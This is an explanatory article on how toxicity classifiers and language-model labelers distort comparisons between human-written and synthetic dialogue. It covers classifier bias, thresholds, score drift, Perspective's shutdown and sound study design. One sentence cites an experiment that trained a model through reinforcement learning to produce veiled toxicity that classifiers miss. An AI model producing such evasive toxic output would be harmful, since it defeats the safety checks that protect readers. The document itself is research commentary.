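Detoxify is a free alternative researchers can run on their own computers. Its makers trained each of its three models on data from one of Jigsaw's three public competitions, according to Unitary's *How well can we detoxify comments online?* Scientific American's *How AI Is Learning to Identify Toxic Online Content* lists threats, insults, obscenity and identity hate among the labels in the first competition. Jigsaw also developed Perspective, so Detoxify is not a fully independent check on it.

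ToxicBERT is a Detoxify model available on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Hanu warns in *Detoxify* that the Hugging Face versions give different results from the Detoxify library. The ToxicBERT scores for the bullying chats may therefore not be on the same scale as the Detoxify scores for Reddit comments or for dialogues about violence against women.

Anyone with the same word list can repeat a profanity count years later, but the count misses misspellings and new slang. A language model used as a labeler can apply a written definition and take the rest of the conversation into account. But its labels depend on the prompt and the exact model, so a study that doesn't report both is hard to repeat.

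### Mistakes that affect dialogue

An early version of Perspective gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". Google's *Pinpointing the Bias* traces this kind of error to the training data, where most comments that mentioned race, religion or gender had a toxic label. Persona sentences often describe identity, so a synthetic dataset whose characters rarely mention their religion or sexuality could score lower than a human-written one without being less toxic.

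Hartmann and colleagues list other kinds of harmless text that Perspective flags too often, including African-American English, slurs that a group has reclaimed, and replies that argue against hate. Perspective also misses hatred that readers need background knowledge to recognise. Its errors vary by language, and it scored one abusive Hindi word 0.10 but the same insult in English 0.97. Detoxify scores swearing as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author", according to its documentation.

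Several of these errors would make human dialogue look more toxic than synthetic dialogue. Crowdworkers and forum users write in their own dialects and swear at friends. Readers in the Reddit experiment often recognised AI comments by their formality and lack of slang. A tool that misclassifies informal language as hostile would therefore exaggerate the difference in toxicity between human and synthetic dialogue.

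### The threshold and the unit

Even if the scores are perfectly accurate, the result depends on how researchers count them. Suppose a human dataset has 100 conversations of 10 messages each, and a synthetic dataset has 100 conversations of 20 messages each. In the human set, 10 conversations each contain four messages that score 0.9, and another 20 each contain one message that scores 0.5. In the synthetic set, one conversation contains one message that scores 0.9, and another 29 each contain one that scores 0.5. All the remaining messages score 0.02.

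| Measure | Human | Synthetic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages above 0.8 | 4.0% | 0.05% | 80 to 1 |
| Conversations with a message above 0.8 | 10% | 1% | 10 to 1 |
| Messages above 0.4 | 6.0% | 1.5% | 4 to 1 |
| Average score of all messages | 0.065 | 0.027 | 2.4 to 1 |
| Conversations with a message above 0.4 | 30% | 30% | 1 to 1 |
| Conversations with an average above 0.4 | 0% | 0% | undefined |

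A researcher could truthfully report from these scores either that human dialogue was 80 times as toxic as synthetic dialogue or that the two were equally toxic.

Persona-Chat and its synthetic counterpart show the same problem on a smaller scale. After round three, the ratio was 53 to 1 in the strong toxicity band but about 4 to 1 in the medium band. The 53-to-1 ratio is also very uncertain because it is based on only one strongly toxic synthetic conversation. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 9 to 1 to about 2,000 to 1.

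The unit also matters because, as Hartmann and colleagues report, Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text (roughly 100 words), a limit missing from its documentation. If Jandaghi and colleagues had submitted whole conversations, Perspective would have left much of the dialogue unscored. The overlapping bands suggest that they scored smaller pieces, but they don't specify the unit.

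Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, show how much a classifier's threshold can affect a result. They measured how the toxic share of comments changed each time the number of comments under a news article doubled. The share rose by 0.15 percentage points according to Detoxify at a threshold of 0.6, and by 1.58 points, about ten times as much, according to IMSYPP, another classifier, at its usual setting. Detoxify had flagged 3.8% of all comments and IMSYPP 37.3%. When Yue and Vance adjusted the thresholds so that both flagged 7.6%, the share that human raters had called toxic, the rises were 0.32 points for Detoxify and 0.34 for IMSYPP, compared with 0.32 from the raters' own labels.

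### Scores that changed without notice

A threshold of 0.8 did not mean the same thing every year. Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time, and users often had no way of knowing. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured the effect by scoring old text again. They used RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 sentences from the web. Its creators had chosen about 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective's scale, using scores from 2020 or earlier. By February 2023, the same sentences had moved a long way down:

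| Toxicity score | Original sentences | Sentences in February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | about 25,000 | 48,600 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | about 25,000 | 25,796 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | about 25,000 | 19,719 |
| 0.75 to 1 | about 25,000 | 5,228 |

The dataset's creators had picked the sentences in the top quarter of the score range for their high scores, so any change to the model would have moved some of them out. It should also have moved some sentences out of the bottom quarter, since those were picked for their low scores, but the number of sentences there nearly doubled. The scores had therefore fallen in general. The dataset splits each sentence into an opening, which serves as a prompt, and a continuation, and the number of prompts scoring above 0.5 fell from 21,744 to 11,676. Profanity scores shifted by about as much as toxicity scores, and threat scores by about twice as much.

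This affected comparisons between language models. HELM, a public benchmark, had scored the output of each of its 37 models when it added the model. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all of it in April 2023, when the benchmark was only about six months old. The share of toxic output changed for only 13 models, but 24 changed rank because each rank depends on the other models' results. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th to 23rd place with the same output. Rescoring also lowered the average score of the worst output per prompt from 0.332 to 0.236 for a method of making models less toxic that other researchers had published only months earlier.

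Drift matters most when researchers compare new scores with old ones. Jandaghi and colleagues don't say when they scored their data, but they probably scored Persona-Chat and the synthetic rounds at about the same time. If so, drift can't explain the gap. Even if they had used Persona-Chat scores from 2020, drift would probably have been too small to explain it. The top quarter of RealToxicityPrompts shrank by a factor of about 5, while the lowest plausible ratio for strongly toxic conversations is about 9.

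### The end of Perspective

Perspective API will shut down on December 31, 2026. It stopped accepting access requests in February and offers no direct help with moving to another tool. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied it, including 61 that used it to evaluate language models. After the shutdown, nobody will be able to check the scores in these papers by running the tool again.

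To limit the damage, Hartmann and colleagues scored 5.9 million texts from 77 public datasets between May and August 2026 and published the results. Those datasets don't include Persona-Chat or Synthetic-Persona-Chat. Researchers who already have access can still score Persona-Chat and the released synthetic conversations until the end of the year. They can't fully reproduce the published counts, because the synthetic release leaves out the strongly toxic conversations and Jigsaw may have changed the model since 2023.

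The archive could still help indirectly because it covers ToxicChat, a collection of messages between people and chatbots, and DiaSafety, a dataset about unsafe chatbot replies. A researcher could use these texts to find the threshold at which a new classifier best agrees with Perspective, then apply that classifier to both versions of Persona-Chat. The results would approximate those of the 2026 version of Perspective rather than the version Jandaghi and colleagues used.

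Anyone can still repeat the main comparison after the shutdown, because Persona-Chat and most of its synthetic counterpart are public. They can score the conversations with another tool and check whether the human ones still come out as more toxic. But if the new tool gives a ratio of 10 to 1, nobody will be able to tell how much of the change comes from the tool and how much from an error in the original count.

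### Language models as labelers

Many researchers will probably replace Perspective with a language model. Yue and Vance tested how this would change findings about online conversations. They used 1,251,487 comments that crowdworkers had already rated for toxicity, from 270,967 reply threads on news sites. A comment counted as toxic if at least half of its raters said so. They then compared these judgements with labels from seven language models and several ordinary classifiers.

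The table shows the results for the crowd, for Claude Haiku 5.5, and for Detoxify when it flagged as many comments as the crowd:

| Measure | Crowd | Haiku | Detoxify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in toxic share per level of replies (percentage points) | −0.12 | +0.93 | +0.01 |
| Change in toxic share when a thread doubles in length (percentage points) | +0.15 | +1.93 | +0.22 |
| Toxic share of replies to toxic comments, relative to replies to other comments | 2.39 | 1.80 | 2.70 |

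Toxicity fell slightly over the course of a thread according to the crowd's labels, but rose clearly according to Haiku's. Haiku's labels also showed a much stronger link between toxicity and thread length, and a weaker tendency for toxic comments to attract toxic replies. Haiku flagged 22% of all comments, almost three times as many as the crowd. That difference explains the weaker tendency to attract toxic replies, but not the rise in toxicity over a thread.

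The rise came mainly from the word "you". Among comments that the crowd considered harmless, Haiku flagged 12.1% of those without "you" or a related word and 50.9% of those with at least four such words. A single human rater flagged 5.9% and 10.0% of the same two groups. People say "you" more often deep in a thread because they are answering somebody. The word appeared in 23% of harmless opening comments and in 61% of harmless comments six or more levels down.

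To check that the word "you" was responsible, Yue and Vance rewrote comments in a sample of the threads. For example, they changed "You're lecturing a fence post" to "They're lecturing a fence post", and Haiku no longer called it toxic. Changing only these words removed 67% of the false rise. The rise got larger when they showed Haiku the comment each reply was answering, and also when they told it that addressing someone is not toxic in itself.

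All seven language models flagged "you" too often, although this affected the trend less for the open models when they flagged as many comments as the crowd. High agreement with human raters doesn't rule out such an error. Yue and Vance prove that a labeler with a kappa of 0.9, which most researchers would consider excellent, could still produce any trend from a fall of 1.30 points per level to a rise of 1.65.

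In synthetic dialogue, the effect may depend on the kind of conversation. In a dataset of dialogues between people and chatbots, Haiku did not flag harmless turns with "you" more often than those without it, but it flagged turns with three or more words like "you" more often. Most harmless turns in that dataset address the other speaker, as they do in small talk between two strangers. Group chats may be more vulnerable. GPT-4o's bullies used "you" and similar words half as often as the human bullies did, so a labeler with this bias would overcount harm more in the human chats. GPT-4o, which Yue and Vance didn't test, labeled those chats.

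### Whether errors could produce the gap

Suppose a tool catches a share *s* of the toxic messages in a dataset and wrongly flags a share *f* of the others. If the true share of toxic messages is π, the tool flags

*s*π + *f*(1 − π).

If *s* and *f* are the same for the human and the synthetic dataset, the measured gap between them is

(*s* − *f*)(πₕ − πₘ),

where πₕ is the true human share and πₘ the true synthetic one. Since *s* − *f* can't be more than 1, identical errors can shrink a gap but can't create one. A false gap requires errors that differ between the datasets.

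The tool may miss hostility in model-written text. *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025) notes that toxicity classifiers are trained on human text, and that text from language models often differs from it. *Decoding the AI Pen* (2024) describes an experiment that used reinforcement learning to make a model produce veiled toxicity that ordinary classifiers had trouble detecting.

Deshpande and colleagues quote some harsh passages that ChatGPT wrote in a formal style. One, written in the role of Julius Caesar, calls a country "a land of barbarians and scoundrels" and its people lazy and corrupt. It scored 0.62. Another calls a form of government "a cancer on our democracy" and scored 0.34. Both scores would reach the medium band in the Persona-Chat comparison, but not the strong one. Formal wording could therefore explain some of the missing strong toxicity, but it explains the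 fall in the medium band less well.

By the earlier estimate, about 3.5% of Persona-Chat's messages and 0.4% of the synthetic ones reached the medium band. If the two datasets were equally toxic and had the same rate of false alarms, this explanation would require Perspective to have detected toxic messages by the model at most about one ninth as often as those by people.

A difference that large seems unlikely in Synthetic-Persona-Chat, whose generator was not prompted to produce bullying. About 3% of its messages about pets, bands and jobs would have to be hostile in a way that Perspective missed. The bullying chats also showed a ninefold difference, but there researchers had asked for hostility. The human messages in those chats included about one toxic message for every two harmful ones, while GPT-4o's included about one for every 17.

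A few people could check for missed hostile messages in about an hour by reading a random sample of 100 unflagged synthetic messages. If 3% of the unflagged messages were hostile, the sample would contain at least one hostile message about 95% of the time. Jandaghi and colleagues report no such check.

False alarms on human text are a more plausible source of error. If neither dataset contained any toxicity, false-alarm rates of 3.5% for the crowdworkers and 0.4% for the model would produce the same counts. The model would then use less slang and teasing than the crowdworkers but be no less abusive. The printed examples of teasing and grumbling suggest that at least some of the human count consists of false alarms. Real rudeness probably accounts for some of the gap and false alarms for the rest, but the published scores can't separate the two.

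Perspective can also influence the models whose output it scores. Hartmann and colleagues report that several developers, including Google, have used it to filter text before training language models. A model trained on filtered text may learn to avoid whatever Perspective flags, including harmless dialect, and so receive low toxicity scores from it. Jandaghi and colleagues don't identify their generator, so it is unclear whether this happened in their case.

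### Findings that hold with more than one tool

The contrast between GPT-4o and Grok-2 in the bullying chats is among the best-supported findings. GPT-4o scored far below the human-written chats and Grok-2 far above them on both a word list and ToxicBERT. The harm labels confirm only the Grok-2 result.

Two kinds of instrument support the claim that LLM-generated small talk is less toxic than human-written small talk. Perspective rated Synthetic-Persona-Chat as less toxic than Persona-Chat, and GPT-4o rated the unfiltered conversations by Njifenjou and colleagues as at least as clean as Persona-Chat. These were different synthetic datasets, so neither result directly confirms the other, and neither supports a particular ratio.

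The results for GPT-5.2 on Reddit and for the simulated Voat forum each depend on a single classifier. Detoxify treats swearing as toxic whatever its purpose, so friendly swearing by people could account for some of the gap on Reddit. The Voat comparison is less reliable because the overall difference was only about a fifth, which a different classifier or threshold could plausibly reverse.

A sound comparison would score both datasets at the same time with at least two tools, one of them not trained on Jigsaw's data. For each tool, the researchers could choose the threshold that flags a fixed share of the human messages, say 5%, and report what share of the synthetic messages it flags. Otherwise, two tools could produce different synthetic-to-human ratios merely because one flags more text. The researchers should count flagged messages as well as flagged conversations, and compare conversations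 of equal length.

Pozzobon and colleagues recommend publishing the generated text, the scores, the code and the date of scoring. For synthetic dialogue, the release should include the conversations that the dataset's builders deleted, or at least their scores. Hartmann and colleagues say that researchers who use a language model as a judge should publish its prompt and settings, and that human labels are preferable where possible.

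Human labeling need not be expensive. In Yue and Vance's method, people label only a sample of comments. The language model helps choose the most informative ones and predicts labels for the rest, and the human labels are then used to correct those predictions. In their simulations, about a thousand human labels were enough to rule out Haiku's false rise. Labeling a similar sample of human and synthetic messages, including many that no tool had flagged, would show how often a classifier misses hostile messages from a model or mistakes a person's joke for an insult. The raters should see the surrounding conversation but not know who wrote it.
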